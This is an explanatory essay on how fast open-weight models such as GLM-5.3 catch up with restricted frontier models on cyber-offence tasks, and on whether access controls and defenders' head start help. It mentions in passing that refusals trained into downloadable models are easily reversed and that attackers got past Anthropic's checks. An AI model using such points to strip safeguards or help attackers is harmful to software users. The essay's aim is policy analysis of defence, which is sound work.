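The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, found GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable at security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses an index that combines several cyber tests.

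Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks used. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tests of particular skills. On a 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer tests of that kind.

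The estimates also cover different periods. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so an average that goes back to 2024 may overstate the gap for today's models. But AISI tested GLM-5.2 against progress up to February, before Mythos Preview, and warned that the result didn't predict how quickly open models would match the larger jump made by Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 matched it quickly, at least on one test, Anthropic's browser-engine comparison in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The gap between 12% and 14% is 50 successes against 56, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, and could easily be chance.

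This doesn't make the models equal at everything. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. It may therefore do better on security tests than its general ability would suggest, and Epoch AI's longer estimate for the same model is consistent with this. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that a rival's open release is dangerous, though the comparison doesn't make its own product look good.

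Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3's ability is useful outside benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped.

Lbath and colleagues also measured the delay between the first system of any kind documented doing this work on real software and the first open-weight model. The delay was about 10 months for finding and validating flaws unaided, and about 14 months for doing so with expert precision. They treat these delays as upper bounds, because people may use a model for some time before anyone publishes a result.

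Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, gave selected security partners access, and released the weights after only two weeks of testing. It also added systems to screen requests and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. AISI explains that such measures don't last because once people can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it, and the refusals it learned in training are often easy to reverse.

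Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro is a weaker model, but at that price a small security team or a criminal can afford many attempts.

### Does a few months' head start help?

Anthropic intended Glasswing to let defenders find and fix flaws first, and never claimed it would keep these abilities from attackers for good. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* reports that in June the company expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights were public before the end of August. That is one developer rather than many, but it left defenders less than five months from the launch of Glasswing, and less than three for the organisations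 that joined in June.

Fasano and colleagues argue that partners used the time well, because they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a flaw early helps only if the software's developers fix it, users install the fix, and attackers would otherwise have found it. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 flaws, and attackers with a later open model would find 300 of them. If users have installed fixes for 40% of those 300 by the time the open model is released, the head start has protected them from 120 flaws. Neither proportion is known for Glasswing.

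Fixes have been slower than discoveries. By November, two months after GLM-5.3 became available to download, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported in open-source software. Partners searching their own code probably did better, as Mozilla did with Firefox. The head start therefore probably helped large companies more than the volunteers whose code those companies use.

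Its value also depends on how many flaws there are. A thorough search leaves attackers with little if flaws are scarce, but they will find others if flaws are plentiful. Lbath and colleagues cite two studies from the 2000s. One found no clear sign that mature software was running out of flaws, while the other found a decline in flaws in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. In the 2026 records, Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that flaws are running out.

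A researcher could now test more directly whether the head start worked by having GLM-5.3 search the April 2026 and current versions of software that Glasswing covered, with the same budget for each. If it worked, the model should find far fewer serious flaws in the current versions. Similar software outside the programme would serve as a comparison, since ordinary maintenance removes flaws too. It would also help to know how many of the flaws that attackers have exploited since August had already been found by Glasswing partners.

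Blanco cites the AI writer Nathan Lambert, who noted in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It may, but a month is short, and investigators seldom learn which model an attacker used. British authorities have reported more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that doesn't prove the release caused harm either, because criminals were already using ARTEX in August.

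Developers can also renew defenders' head start by giving them a stronger model. By the time GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5, so vetted defenders still had the stronger model. This helps them as long as a stronger model finds flaws that a weaker one misses. But Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without the restricted models.

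### The evidence on access controls

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 responses to agents that find vulnerabilities. They rated the evidence for access controls on models as weak, because companies have introduced identity checks but nobody has measured an effect on misuse. This rating doesn't mean that the controls have failed. They also gave a weak grade to most of the newer measures that depend on language models.

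Only one measure, using programming languages that prevent memory errors, received a strong grade. It works whichever model the attacker has. On Android, memory errors fell from 76% of platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

Control of a model had a visible effect in at least one case. Anthropic was able to see and disrupt the espionage campaign it reported in November 2025 because the attackers were using its service. It could not have done so if they had downloaded the model. However, the attackers had already got past Anthropic's checks.

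Counts of rejected applicants or banned accounts aren't enough to show whether restrictions work. If a company turns away 100 criminals and 90 of them switch to an open-weight model, the controls have stopped at most 10. The weaker model may still slow the other 90 or limit the harm they do, so that effect is worth measuring too. Companies could also publish how often they wrongly refuse defenders, which would show how much the controls hinder legitimate work.

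Lbath and colleagues conclude that restrictions delay the spread of these abilities by only months, and that defenders should assume attackers have them. The security researcher Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also wants policy to move beyond denying attackers access to the best models. Both arguments are compatible with developers keeping their safeguards. A few months can be enough to install a patch, and a check that stops careless or unskilled criminals may be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop a spy agency.

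### What governments are doing

The US government has mostly relied on testing and voluntary review. In June the Trump administration signed an executive order on AI security that CyberScoop describes as scaled back. The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't so far cover open ones.

It is odd that the framework leaves out open-weight models, because a review before release would matter most for them. Their developers can't tighten the safeguards after release, as a closed model's developer can. CAISI does test open-weight models, but its published assessments have come after release. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 three weeks after the release, when anyone could already have downloaded the model.

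The June order on Anthropic's models shows that the government is also willing to restrict access directly. Leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, according to a source close to the administration cited by Lawfare. These companies would gain commercially from a ban, just as Z.ai gains from open release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with advanced cyber skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

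A US ban would do little about the models that most worry its supporters. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, and a US law could not stop them from releasing more or remove the copies people already have. The ban would mainly restrict people who follow the law, including defenders like Ng's team.

Britain treats the delay as time to prepare. AISI describes it as a short window before anyone can use today's most advanced cyber abilities without the same safeguards. AISI also recognises the benefits of open models, such as the ability to run them privately, and recommends combining several safety measures instead of relying on one. The NCSC urges organisations to get basic security right and use AI in their defences.
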